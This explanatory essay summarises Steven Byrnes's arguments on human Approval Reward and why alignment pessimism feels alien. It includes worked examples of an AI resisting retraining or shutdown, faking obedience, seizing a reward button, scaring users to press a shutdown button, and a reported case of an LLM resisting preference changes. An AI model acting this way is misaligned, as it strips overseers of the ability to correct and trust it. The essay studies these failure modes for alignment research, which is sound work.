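# Steven Byrnes on why arguments that AI alignment is hard seem alien to human intuitions

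## The disagreement and the human motive Byrnes thinks explains it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the full range of things people can do, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human abilities. Researchers disagree sharply about how hard it will be to align such systems, largely because they expect different kinds of agents to result if nobody takes special measures.

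One camp expects advanced AI to be a ruthless consequentialist. "Consequentialist" here means an agent that searches for actions that will bring about the future it wants, not a follower of the ethical theory. A ruthless one doesn't care about others for their own sake, and will lie, manipulate or harm whenever this serves its goals. This camp argues that a system that could found a company and run it for years cannot be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. One obvious explanation is that it has goals and searches for whatever achieves them. Power helps with almost any goal, and an agent that someone has switched off achieves nothing, so agents with very different goals should seek many of the same means. Researchers call this argument instrumental convergence. The agent's search takes other people's interests into account only if someone has built them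 into it.

The other camp argues from minds we can already observe. Most people do not usually behave like this, and neither do large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, which developers first train to predict human-written text and then train further. To this camp, the pessimists seem to have stopped checking their theory against the world. The pessimists answer that their critics simply assume future AI will resemble present AI.

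Steven Byrnes (2025) proposed an explanation of why the two sides talk past each other. He set it out in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, which appeared on 3 December 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers debate many such questions. Byrnes is a physicist by training who works on AI safety in Boston as a research fellow at Astera, and he is particularly interested in the brain's algorithms. He belongs to the first camp. He worries about "brain-like" AI built on reinforcement learning (RL), in which actions that lead to a reward signal become more likely. Such an AI would also plan with a learned model of the world, as he thinks the brain does.

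That last comparison is a problem for Byrnes, because if brains run on reinforcement learning and planning, and such systems tend towards ruthlessness, we would expect most people to be ruthless. He thinks his own camp cannot explain well why they aren't, and he names three explanations he finds unsatisfying.

One explanation is that people are just not smart or reflective enough to be ruthless optimizers. Sociopaths are a problem for that idea, because some of them accomplish difficult things with ordinary human intelligence. Byrnes estimates that they make up about 1% of people. A second explanation is evolved modularity, the view that evolution equipped the mind with many specialised parts, some of them social. Byrnes objects to it in a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026). A genome might in principle specify a list of social concepts, but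 the hard part is connecting those concepts to sights, sounds and situations, and a brain has to learn the connections. The third is shard theory, the view that human values are a collection of context-bound impulses left behind by past rewards. He offers no argument against it in the December post beyond the general verdict that the existing explanations are wrong, vague or otherwise unsatisfying.

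Byrnes attributes the disagreement to a single feature of human motivation, which he calls Approval Reward. People have it, idealized maximizing agents do not, and the two camps make opposite assumptions about whether future AI will have it. Byrnes says explicitly that this diagnosis is the point of the post. He also expects future AI to lack Approval Reward and therefore to be dangerous, but a reader can accept the diagnosis and reject that forecast. He suggests that a pessimist may see a possible route around the technical obstacles, since something evidently makes people decent, while an optimist may find human decency less reassuring, since it depends on a mechanism that a machine might not have.

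A LessWrong moderator curated the post, selecting it for special attention on the site, and praised the search for hidden sources of disagreement. The moderator called the thesis "quite plausible" but did not endorse it. Other readers were less happy, and one angrily objected to the starting question because it treats ruthlessness as the natural state of an intelligent mind and kindness as the anomaly. This reader argued that humans, our only example of human-level general intelligence, are deeply social. The reader added that a dangerous AI would need a fine understanding of how people think and feel, which in humans is closely tied to empathy.

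Byrnes replied that people can easily understand others without feeling compassion for them. Sociopaths understand people well enough to use them. Ordinary people use their understanding of enemies to outwit them, and jailers lock doors because they know that prisoners want to leave. If people can switch off or reverse their compassion without losing this understanding, then compassion seems to be an addition to intelligence rather than a part of it. This is good evidence about humans, but it doesn't establish what a mind with a different history would be like, so the objector has a point that the pessimists need a separate argument for their default assumption.

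### How Approval Reward works

A reward function is the rule, in a brain or a program, that decides which situations produce reward. Byrnes thinks the human one has dozens of terms for innate drives, such as one that counts pain as bad and one that counts eating when hungry as good. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic essay on his work in Asterisk, describes how he divides the brain into two subsystems. The "learning subsystem", mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts life with little useful content and builds a model of the world. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by heredity and supplies the signals from which the learning subsystem learns what is worth pursuing.

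Approval Reward, one of the terms on that list, acts most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. Byrnes imagines himself with someone called Zoe. His brain produces positive reward if Zoe seems to feel good while paying attention to him, and negative reward if she seems to feel bad. Through ordinary reinforcement, he comes to want Zoe to like him and what he is doing.

The signal then spreads from these encounters to similar situations, including ones in which Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think. Most of the theory depends on this step, which needs a mechanism because a fixed circuit in the hypothalamus cannot contain learned ideas such as "colleague" or "reputation". An essay in Asterisk gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist, because evolution could not have wired in the concept of a scientist.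 Byrnes proposes a set of learned predictors called Thought Assessors. Each one uses activity in the learning subsystem to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, keeping the inputs that help and weakening those that do not. Once an assessor has learned which thoughts tend to come before a bad social moment, such a thought can trigger the innate reaction even when nobody else is present.

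People care much more about some opinions than others, especially those of people they like and who seem important, whom Byrnes calls "friends and idols". He notes that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore, or deliberately defy, the norms of forty-year-olds. He also distinguishes the drive from a related one, Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's pleasure feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad, whether or not the friend is thinking about oneself. He attributes both drives to one "compassion / spite circuit", whose rewards he divided into four streams in *Social drives 1* (November 2025). The other two streams apply to enemies, with the good and bad feelings reversed.

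If Byrnes is right, this drive explains much of social life. People seek credit and avoid blame because praise from someone they admire is rewarding in itself and reproach is punishing. They seek status, in the sense of being people whom others are glad to see. They also pick up the norms of those they admire and take pride in keeping them, even when no one is watching. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans, for example, enjoys wearing them at home. On his account, pride is the small reward people get from imagining approval. The same drive shapes which of their own desires people are glad to have.

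Byrnes thinks people constantly imagine how they would appear to others, and he would not be surprised if this gave an ordinary person a little reward 10,000 times a day. The number is a guess, and he adds that people may not notice themselves doing it. He gives the example of rereading one of his blog posts after someone important to him has praised it. He could not explain why he wasted time this way until he realised he was imagining that person reading each paragraph.

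The drive can produce bad behavior as well as good. When a commenter took Byrnes to be celebrating it, he emphatically rejected that reading and listed blame-avoidance, jockeying for credit, sycophancy and status competition among its products. The wish to be thought helpful produces real help, but it also leads subordinates to sugar-coat bad news and officials to feign ignorance of problems. Powerful people surround themselves with flatterers partly because they enjoy flattery and partly because the flatterers want the approval of somebody important. The norms people end up proud of depend on whom they admire, and the drive itself does little to restrict them.

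According to a related theory, which is older and simpler, people pursue prestige and choose most of what they do to get more of it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes grants that prestige is sometimes a very important motive but thinks the theory's supporters overrate how much it explains. Suppose he brings Zoe good news. On the prestige theory, he looks forward to the admiration this will earn him later, whereas on his own theory Zoe's pleasure is already the reward and any later admiration is a bonus. He concedes that the two theories predict nearly the same behaviour, so we cannot tell which is right by watching people deliver good news.

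### Rewarding behaviour and rewarding thoughts

A trained animal or robot might learn only to perform, whereas Byrnes thinks this reward produces pride in following a rule. He attributes the difference to what the reward function takes as its input. A "behaviorist" reward function depends only on outward actions and events, while a non-behaviorist one also depends on what the agent is thinking. Human brains have rewards of both kinds, and Byrnes counts the pleasure of good food as more or less behaviorist. He says the reward functions in the RL research literature are almost all behaviorist.

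Byrnes gives the example of a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button on noticing that the robot is following the rules. He expects the robot to acquire something closer to a desire for someone to notice it following the rules, rather than to value rule-following and even take pride in it, as one might hope. The robot loses no reward for an unobserved violation, and it gets the same reward for convincingly faking obedience as for obeying. If cheating brings some other benefit, learning will therefore favour cheating whenever the robot can hide it. The secrecy matters because a robot that could see the button would come to want it pressed, and would sooner or later try to seize it.

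Approval Reward works differently because it responds to thoughts. A person who plans to break a rule in secret often briefly imagines how a friend would react. That thought is unpleasant even before the person acts, and whether or not the friend ever finds out. The reward function can in effect read the person's thoughts, because it is inside the same head. The feeling also doesn't vanish when the person knows they are safe. Byrnes compares it to the anxiety of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which doesn't go away at once even if the person is certain that the spider cannot get out.

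The contrast with the robot is less clean than it looks, and Byrnes has argued the other side himself. He reports in the *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that when he feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. That makes him sound much like the robot. On further introspection, he finds that he dreads exposure even for lies the other person would not mind, but it hardly bothers him to annoy people by disagreeing in public when he is confident he is right. He seems to be protecting a picture of himself as honest and correct. This is one man's introspection, and he describes himself as more neurotic than most, so it illustrates the distinction more than it supports it. He also accepts that Approval Reward creates some ordinary consequentialist desires, such as the wish to meet and impress a real person next month. The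 human motive is therefore a mixture, and his claim requires only that pride in what one is doing now is part of it.

### How well the psychology holds up

The brain circuit is the least secure part of Byrnes's explanation. He inferred that something like the groups of cells at its centre, in the hypothalamus, should exist, but nobody has identified them. In July 2026 he still called the circuit "putative". An Asterisk essayist who agrees with him that the brain's steering system has lessons for AI alignment calls the wider theory "far from validated in its details".

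The essay collects evidence that fits Byrnes's explanation. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types lies in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had written many specific instructions there. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has found hypothalamic circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact on reunion. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the remembered song of a tutor, and the response changes when the bird sings to a mate instead of practising alone. So brains can compute reward from an internal comparison, and the hypothalamus handles social needs. These findings make Byrnes's kind of mechanism more believable, but none of them concerns a reward for what another individual feels about oneself, which his explanation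 requires.

Whether the drive is innate matters for the argument about AI. If people learn to care about approval because approval benefits them, other learning systems might learn to care about it in the same way. A reader raised this possibility with Byrnes, suggesting that when the future is too uncertain to calculate, asking what one's community would approve of is a sensible rule of thumb. That could explain why people tip in restaurants they will never visit again.

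Byrnes said he felt strongly that the drive is innate, and gave several reasons. The behaviour starts early in life and appears reliably. People differ in how much they care about fitting in, much as they differ in other drives. His main reason was that people generally cannot stop caring whether others admire them, even when they know that nothing else depends on it. He contrasted this with sociopaths, who he thought have very weak Approval Reward and will freely play for pity because looking pitiable doesn't bother them.

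Byrnes also argues, more theoretically, that when someone wants to do something, either an innate reward regularly follows within a second or so, or the person is consciously doing it as a means to something else. Eating good food is an example of the first, and driving to the restaurant with the meal in mind is an example of the second. People who blush or show off are rarely thinking about the long-term benefits of status, so he concludes that an immediate reward must be involved. The rule comes from Byrnes's own model of how the brain learns, so someone who doubts the model has no reason to accept the rule.

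In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2024) gives reasons to be careful with the more familiar kinds of evidence. She criticises the view that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for social rules. Its defenders point out that every known culture has norms and that children adopt them young. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult, and six-year-olds will give something up to punish an unfair division between two other parties. Adults cooperate in anonymous one-off games and spend their own money to punish freeloaders. The defenders also cite people who tip at restaurants they will never revisit as a sign of inherited motivation. Byrnes's reader took the same behaviour as a sign of a learned strategy, which suggests that the behaviour alone is weak evidence for either explanation.

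Heyes thinks the evidence better fits a different account, in which people inherit general-purpose processes that do many jobs in many species. On top of these, each child develops specifically normative thinking through social interaction, building it from reasoning and the understanding of other minds. She calls the result a "cognitive gadget", a distinctively human way of thinking that culture has shaped and passes on, as genes pass on an instinct. The early onset of normative thinking is weak evidence against this, because a three-year-old has already had three years of praise and correction. She says she wants to set up a contest between the two theories rather than declare a winner, and complains that researchers have hardly tested them against each other.

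Heyes's argument challenges only part of Byrnes's account. Byrnes thinks people learn the content of norms and inherit only the reward for approval, so he does not claim that evolution gave them a rule-processing module. An inherited liking for approval could be among the materials from which children build Heyes's gadget. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophical paper, shows how such a combination might work. Its thesis is that approval and disapproval have acted as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and that norms spread from person to person this way. This requires that people find approval rewarding, but not that they are born finding it so. Heyes does give reason to doubt Byrnes's confidence that early and reliable behaviour points to an inherited drive, since a culture that trains every child can also produce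 such behaviour.

Experiments on "social reward" support the modest half of his claim. Approval, smiles and attractive faces work as rewards: people will pay or make an effort to get them, and they raise activity in the striatum, a region that also responds to other rewards. But when Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 studies covering 42,118 human participants and animal subjects in *Defining Social Reward*, they found no agreement on what makes a reward social. Researchers also disagree about whether social rewards are primary, meaning that we are biologically disposed to like them, or secondary, meaning that we learn to like them early because we depend on other people for food and shelter. The case for primary status is strongest for things like touch and happy faces, and more complicated for being well thought of.

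The experiments also tend to miss the situation that Byrnes considers central, in which two people attend to each other and respond to each other's reactions. Approval Reward should be strongest in that situation. Stijovic and colleagues found that human studies rely heavily on pictures and other purely visual stimuli, while animal studies more often use live encounters. Brain activity differs considerably between watching someone and interacting with them.

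Better experiments would still need a sharper hypothesis. One reader complained that Approval Reward can be stretched to cover a wide range of behavior, and could not see what it predicts that a rival account would not. Byrnes agrees that it is only one of many dozens of human drives and that people often act for other reasons. This makes the theory more believable but harder to test, because any behavior that approval doesn't explain can be attributed to another drive.

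## Changing goals, inner conflict and deference: the first three intuitions

People have preferences about their own desires, which researchers call meta-preferences. A student may want to want to study, and a smoker may wish the craving would go away. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes bases his first three reasons on an account of where these preferences come from.

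Byrnes starts with the effects that wanting some thing X can have. In pathway 1, the most obvious, an agent that wants X may act on the desire and get X, along with whatever tends to come with it. In pathway 2A, something like a mind-reader in the agent's surroundings may treat the agent better or worse for wanting X. In pathway 2B, the mind-reader is the agent's own reward function, which responds to the thought of wanting X whether or not the agent ever acts on it.

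If only pathway 1 operates, an agent's meta-preferences match its ordinary desires. The main effect of wanting X is getting X, so an agent that thinks X is good will also think wanting X is good, and it has no other basis for judging its desires. Byrnes thinks his own camp treats this as the default for AI. Approval Reward works through pathway 2B, so people mostly want to have the desires that their friends and idols would admire, which can be quite different from the desires they do have.

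Byrnes leaves pathway 2A aside. He thinks it might also get around many of the pessimists' arguments, but has its own problems. People probably have a little of it, since they can't perfectly hide their intentions.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Most people think it is normal, and often good, for someone's goals to change over a lifetime. They criticize some changes as "brainwashing" or "flip-flopping" but praise others as "growth" or "open-mindedness".

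Instrumental convergence predicts instead that an agent with only pathway 1 will tend to resist changes to its goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI wants cancer cured. It expects a 60% chance of success if it keeps that goal, and 5% if its developers retrain it to care about something else. It compares these futures using its current goal, so it counts retraining as a loss of 55 percentage points, even though the retrained AI would be perfectly content. Now suppose the developers will delete the AI if they catch it resisting, which would leave no chance of a cure. Resisting still gives a better chance of a cure unless the AI is more than about 92% likely to be caught, since an 8% chance of escape times 60% is roughly the 5% it would get by submitting.

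The agent needs no survival instinct or special attachment to its goals to want to keep them. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which Raemon posted on LessWrong in September 2025, collects arguments on this subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about alignment. One of them concerns an AI that cares only about filling the world with titanium cubes. Such an AI should want agents that care about titanium cubes to exist, because they make more cubes likely. It is one of those agents, so it should want to stay as it is.

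Byrnes thinks an RL agent wouldn't learn to accept changes to its reward function, even if the function had changed many times before. At any given moment, the agent's current desires guide its plans, and any desires about the future give it a reason to resist such changes. He adds that it would protect its desires rather than the reward function that produced them. For example, an agent that wanted only reward might rewrite the function to give infinite reward, while making sure that it kept wanting reward.

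By comparison, imagine a cancer researcher whose friends and heroes admire people who follow the evidence into new fields. She wants cancer cured, but she is also proud that she would change direction for a good reason. If a colleague persuades her that malaria matters more, she can welcome the change even though it makes her less likely to cure cancer, because her pride in being open-minded doesn't depend on curing it.

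People do protect some of their values, as MIRI's researchers point out. Almost nobody would take a pill that made them want to murder people, however much their future self would enjoy it. But Byrnes's account also predicts this refusal, because few people have friends who would admire a wish to murder. He says people are generally happy for even their meta-preferences to change, provided the change looks good by their existing meta-preferences. So we can't use the murder pill to decide which account of human motivation is right. A change like the researcher's is a better test, because her current goal conflicts with the kind of person she is proud to be.

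Byrnes also qualifies his claim. Approval Reward influences which desires people endorse, and those desires influence whom they admire, so this loop can mildly lock some desires in. Approval Reward can also give someone an ordinary goal, such as impressing a particular person, and they then have the usual reason to keep it. He claims only that, to a first approximation, the pride people take in their desires creates no particular pressure to preserve them.

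### Desires and urges

People often want candy without wanting to want it, or dislike homework while wishing they liked it. Psychologists call a want "ego-syntonic" (in everyday terms, a desire) when the person accepts it as their own, and "ego-dystonic" (an urge) when it feels like an intrusion.

Byrnes gives the example of someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If this person's friends praise the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, he will probably think of walking as what he really wants, and blame a missed walk on his addiction to a book. Among studious friends, he would think of reading as what he really wants, and complain that restlessness had kept him from it. His two motives are the same in both cases. Byrnes attributes the difference to Approval Reward, which affects thoughts like "I am a reader" more than thoughts about the book, because thinking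 about oneself tends to bring up how one looks to others.

On Byrnes's account, desires and urges both come from the innate reward function. Approval Reward is the main source of desires, which people endorse, and the other terms mostly produce urges. Byrnes sees some truth in the idea that desires and urges come from different parts of the mind, but he thinks two versions of it are wrong. A senior funder of AI safety work told him that urges come from human nature and desires from reason. Jeff Hawkins, who has written about both the brain and AI, assigns urges to the brainstem and desires to the neocortex, and partly for that reason dismisses the risk that AGI will cause human extinction.

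This affects how an AI might change when it reflects on what it wants. People use reflection to find ways to resist their urges, for instance by keeping candy out of the house, and this can change their behavior a great deal. An AI with something like Approval Reward might change even more, because it would have more ways to modify itself. An AI without it would have only its ordinary desires, and Byrnes expects reflection mainly to make it better at pursuing them. He allows for other complications, such as an AI discovering that the concepts behind its goals don't fit the world. In this respect the human-like AI could be harder to plan for, since reflection might lead it to drop a motive its developers were relying on.

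An AI without Approval Reward could still want two things that compete. It might get more of one by ceasing to want the other, so one desire might in principle lead it to remove the other. Byrnes tentatively thinks this is unlikely, for a mathematical reason. Suppose an agent maximizes log x + log y, where x and y are the amounts it gets of two things it values. Suppose also that it has 10 hours to divide between them, and that each hour produces one unit.

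A logarithm rises more and more slowly, so each extra hour spent on one thing adds less than the hour before. Moving a little time from y to x gains about 1/x per hour moved and loses about 1/y, so the total, log x + log y, is highest at 5 hours each. With natural logarithms this split scores about 3.2, while 9 hours and 1 hour score about 2.2. If the agent deleted its desire for y, its future self would spend all 10 hours on x. The present agent judges that plan by its current formula, in which log y falls without limit as y approaches zero, so it has a very strong reason to keep both desires and no reason to delete either.

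The example shows that an agent can want two things forever without inner conflict. But it assumes that the agent makes every choice using one formula that weighs both desires, and it doesn't show that real AI systems would be built this way. If different desires controlled the agent's actions at different times, the agent might still act on one desire to remove the other.

### Helpfulness and correction

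Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who pioneered training AI from human feedback, once said that normal people trying to help some creatures would try a different tactic if the creatures really disliked the help. He was arguing that a powerful AI might care at least slightly about humans, as humans care slightly about weaker animals. Nate Soares of MIRI disagreed, partly because creatures with inconsistent preferences might accept every step of the help and still end up in a situation they would have rejected at the start.

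Byrnes agrees with Christiano about normal people, and attributes this to Approval Reward. Concern for the creatures' welfare might not be enough, because a helper who cared only about the result could press on, expecting gratitude later. The helper must also mind being disliked now. Byrnes would expect an AI to share the intuition if it had a similar drive, but sees no reason to expect this otherwise.

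Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. MIRI's researchers call it "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with the machinery that makes an agent capable. To solve hard problems, an agent has to find strategies nobody anticipated and get around obstacles instead of giving up. Its developers' safeguards can also be obstacles to its goal, and it can find a way past them with the same kind of thinking it uses to come up with a clever invention.

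MIRI tried to find a simple exception to this, using an agent with two utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes. U1 rewards following the user's instructions, and U2 rewards shutting down cleanly. Pressing a button should switch the agent from U1 to U2. If programmers just write code that makes the switch, an agent running on U1 will predict that a press leads to a worse future by U1's standard, so it will guard the button or delete the code.

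A better idea is to give the agent a single function, V, that equals U1 if nobody presses the button and U2 if somebody does. The agent then has no reason to delete the code, but it has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. It will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening the user, if shutting down is the easier way to score well, and it will try to prevent the press if following instructions is easier.

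The programmers could rescale the two functions so that the agent expects the same score, say 10 points, whether or not someone presses the button. But if a setback then cuts its expected score under U1 to 7, a press would gain it 3 points, so it wants someone to press the button. Another proposed repair was equivalent to making the agent believe that nobody could ever press the button, which also gave it a reason to terrify the user after a setback. MIRI held workshops on the problem, and the participants included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody found a good solution. MIRI's researchers concede that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory, for example.

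A commenter on Raemon's post thought that the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent acts as if it maximizes a score over outcomes, describes people, companies and LLMs poorly, so puzzles that assume it may not tell us much about real minds. Raemon replied that the assumptions might still be close enough to the truth for the lessons to carry over. On Byrnes's diagnosis, the agent in the button puzzle has only pathway 1. He says that, as far as he can tell, Approval Reward doesn't even fit into frameworks like the standard theory under common assumptions. A person who accepts correction gracefully may be proud of accepting it, and neither U1 nor U2 represents that pride. The failed repairs are therefore good evidence about agents that value only outcomes, but weaker evidence about agents that also care what kind of agent they are.

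Experiments on LLMs have not settled the argument. MIRI's researchers cite a 2024 result in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, and say that informed people had expected such behavior since the 2000s. One commenter objected that a follow-up study found about equally capable models that didn't resist, so intelligence alone can't explain the resistance. Another replied that models may recognize contrived tests, in which case fixing their behavior in those tests tells us little about what they would do in real situations.

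Max Harms, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, proposes keeping the goal-directed agent but making corrigibility its only goal. If an AI is also supposed to cure cancer, that main goal works against its corrigibility, as in the example with the 60% chance. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, a page from the website of the MIRI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that special exceptions for correction are more fragile than a unified set of dispositions. Harms's proposal avoids this weakness, but it doesn't remove MIRI's other worry, that training for corrigibility may produce something that only resembles it under training conditions.

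Perhaps a selfish AI would learn to be helpful anyway. The reader who suggested to Byrnes that caring about approval is a sensible rule of thumb thought a sufficiently intelligent AI might arrive at the same rule.

Byrnes accepts that learning can imitate an innate drive up to a point. An agent with no innate fear of heights would still learn not to dance at the edge of a cliff. But he says a smart agent also learns why a rule of thumb works, and drops it when it no longer helps. He used to think it wise to wear boots in the snow. Now that he understands why, he sometimes goes without them, and does better than if he always wore them. A selfish AI would likewise stop being helpful when that no longer served its interests.

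This reply is most convincing for an AI that can reliably tell when following the rule no longer benefits it. An AI that might misjudge its chances, and would lose a lot if caught, could have selfish reasons to stay helpful for a long time. But those reasons weaken as the AI becomes more powerful, which is when people would most need its help to be sincere.

By this argument, a good planner could do without the drive. Byrnes says evolution gave it to people because they are often poor planners, especially when young. He compares the drive to pain. People who cannot feel pain are often careless about injuries, even when they know they will suffer for it later. Wanting approval for its own sake similarly gets people to do useful things they would otherwise forget or not bother to do.

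### Building approval into an AI

Byrnes says he doesn't currently believe Approval Reward would be a great idea for AGI, though it might turn out to be one with a lot of careful design. One reader worried that an AGI might game the drive by editing its own mind and fooling people, whereas humans can't do the first and find the second hard. Byrnes has "strong concerns" of the same kind, but no proof either way.

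He returned to the problem of fooling the approver in March 2026, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. The title refers to Christiano's idea from the 2010s of an AI that does only what its human supervisor would want. Christiano hoped to build one with a family of methods called Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA). Byrnes doesn't think those methods would work very well, but he wants to save the idea.

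He borrows his analysis from the alignment researcher Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximize the output of its utility function has a reason to edit the function so that it gives high scores. The remedy is to judge every plan by the current function, which will normally give editing it a low score. Similarly, an agent that tries to maximize a human's evaluation has a reason to deceive or brainwash the human. The remedy would be to judge every plan by what the human thinks now, before any brainwashing.

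The March post adds the proposal that human pride already works like this. Byrnes imagines that Alex greatly admires Hugh, and that Hugh prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. The real Hugh would be impressed if the trick worked, but the Hugh in Alex's imagination is appalled as soon as Alex considers it. The plan therefore feels bad, and Alex is less likely to carry it out, though he may still do so if other motives are stronger. Byrnes reasons that if this happens in people, something like it may be possible in a brain-like AGI, with the AI in Alex's place and its supervisor in Hugh's.

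Two problems that Demski raised remain unsolved. The first is that no human could inspect all the AI's plans, since even one person considers millions of plans a year and an AI might need billions or trillions of evaluations. The AI would have to learn a substitute for its supervisor, and nobody knows what would happen where the substitute differed from the real person. The second is that the substitute might limit what the AI can do. If the AI is inventing new technology, its plans may involve concepts the supervisor has never heard of, and a substitute that accurately imitated the supervisor couldn't judge them. According to Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposed asking how the supervisor would rate an action if given powerful computers, many assistants, hindsight and a very long time. Byrnes doesn't believe Christiano's methods for implementing such ideas would work.

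Alex's honesty also depends on whose approval he imagines. One of Byrnes's readers reported deliberately replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character. The reader, previously "pathologically selfless", then took pride in acting selfishly and was hardly affected by the deaths of loved ones. This is a single anonymous report, but it describes a human with no special access to their own brain doing the kind of self-editing that the other reader feared from an AGI.

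An AI might also give human approval little weight from the beginning. Another reader pointed out that people don't choose their lunch to please birds, even though birds have preferences too. An AGI might regard us the same way, and care only about the opinions of other AIs. Byrnes answered that this depends on the details of a design that nobody has produced yet, since programmers could adjust things that have no counterpart in a brain. For example, he has considered permanently fixing the setting that makes people treat others as friends or enemies, so that the AI would regard everyone as a friend. That would remove spite, but he suspects it might also make the AI worse at modelling the feelings of people who have it.

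Even an AI that cared deeply about human approval might not be safe. One commenter compared it to a machine that maximizes smiles, which would be bad for people who want to smile because they are happy. Under the March post, another asked how anyone could ground imagined approval, since nothing corrects it if it drifts from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for aligning AGI and was still looking for one. In the post, he says "I don't know" whether the human example leads to safe AGI. He studies pride as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds, to learn principles for a machine that might look nothing like a bird.

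## Long-term plans, institutions and using other people: the last three intuitions

### Plans that take years

Byrnes thinks pride also explains how people carry out long-term plans. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes an 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class now. Because the rewards of being a doctor are so far away, something has to make the class worth attending today.

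RL systems usually handle delay with a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks the weight of a reward for every step the agent has to wait. If one step is a day, 15 years is 5,475 steps. Even a discount factor of 0.99 would shrink a reward that far away to about 10^-24 of its original weight, so the medical career would count for almost nothing compared with an evening off. For the reward to keep half its weight, the factor would have to be about 0.99987.

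Such a high discount factor still wouldn't help the student, because the usual kind of RL agent learns from the results of many earlier attempts at the same task, and this student has never become a doctor before. Byrnes concludes that the discount factor is irrelevant and that something must be rewarding the student now. He thinks this reward is almost always Approval Reward.

He explains saving up for a car the same way. Going without things for three months is unpleasant, but the saver is proud of the plan and tells friends about it, or at least imagines telling them. If the pride outweighs the unpleasantness, the saver isn't really suffering now for a benefit later.

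Byrnes thinks people are so used to this that they distrust anyone who starts a long plan without any prospect of approval. His example is earning to give, which means taking a better-paid job to donate the money. The idea comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He says most people who hear about it assume anyone doing it is lying and just wants the money and status. Earning to give has become more common over the past decade, and he thinks this is probably because a community now admires it.

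He sees the same distrust in films, where villains make the clever, unconventional plans. To avoid cherry-picking, he took his examples from the two films he had watched most recently. In *Avengers: Infinity War*, the heroes could save trillions of lives by letting their friend Vision die, which Vision is begging them to do. They try to save everyone and fail, and the film still treats their choice as heroic.

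An AI without Approval Reward would need no such encouragement. Byrnes expects its preferences about the future to drive its decisions, not just to settle close calls. He thinks people find this hard to believe because few humans are like that. Sociopaths resemble such an AI in some ways, as do unusually "agentic" people, who pursue their goals with little regard for convention. But he says even agentic people often become that way by learning that others will approve.

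The car example prompted the complaint that Approval Reward can be stretched to explain almost anything. Suppose a woman secretly saves money to leave a family whose opinion she values. Nobody around her approves, but a defender of the theory can always say she imagines a friend who would. Unless we decide in advance whose opinion matters to her, no plan could count against the theory.

Another reader suggested that people simply enjoy making progress towards a goal. This reader's ageing parents had started exercising, only partly for their child's approval. The discount arithmetic shows only that something has to feel good today, not whether that something is pride or progress.

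Byrnes replied that other innate drives can also lead to long-term plans. A hungry person may drive for an hour to buy food while feeling embarrassed about it, so the plan goes ahead despite Approval Reward. He also described someone who enjoys a restaurant and returns a month later, working out the holiday bus timetable and walking around construction to get there. Neither plan lasts 15 years, but in both, people work towards a later reward without being motivated by pride. Byrnes therefore needs more evidence for his claim that the motive in cases like the student's is "almost always" approval.

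Researchers could look for evidence by measuring the pride people expect to feel before they act. According to the University of California, Santa Barbara, the anthropologist John Tooby and his coauthors predicted that the pride people expect to feel about an action would track how much others around them would value it. Researchers could then test whether people abandon long plans when the expected pride falls but the expected payoff doesn't. Earning to give would be a good case to study. If Byrnes is right, meeting people who admire the practice should persuade more people to take it up than hearing the argument for it.

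One reader thought Byrnes's account should make us more optimistic about human-level AI. If people's abilities don't come mainly from consequentialist planning, an AI with similar abilities might not need much of it either. The easiest way to build one might even involve something like Approval Reward, which would also make it safer.

Byrnes disagreed. He thinks consequentialist planning does explain the abilities that let humans build a technological civilization, and that Approval Reward mostly affects what people want, not how well they get it. His post was about the median person, who he thinks spends much of life trying to fit in. He doubts that humans would have invented science if everyone did this all the time. The reader mostly agreed, and noted that psychopaths can learn language and accomplish things.

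Psychopaths show that a mind can be capable without much Approval Reward. But Byrnes thinks the drive makes up for poor planning in people. If so, an AI with the same weakness might also benefit from it, though he doesn't expect AGI to plan that poorly.

### Institutions that mostly work

People who live in countries with honest courts and tax officials tend to assume that such institutions more or less maintain themselves. Byrnes contrasts this with the cryptocurrency world, where designers commonly assume that anyone may be a thief and any group may be plotting against any other.

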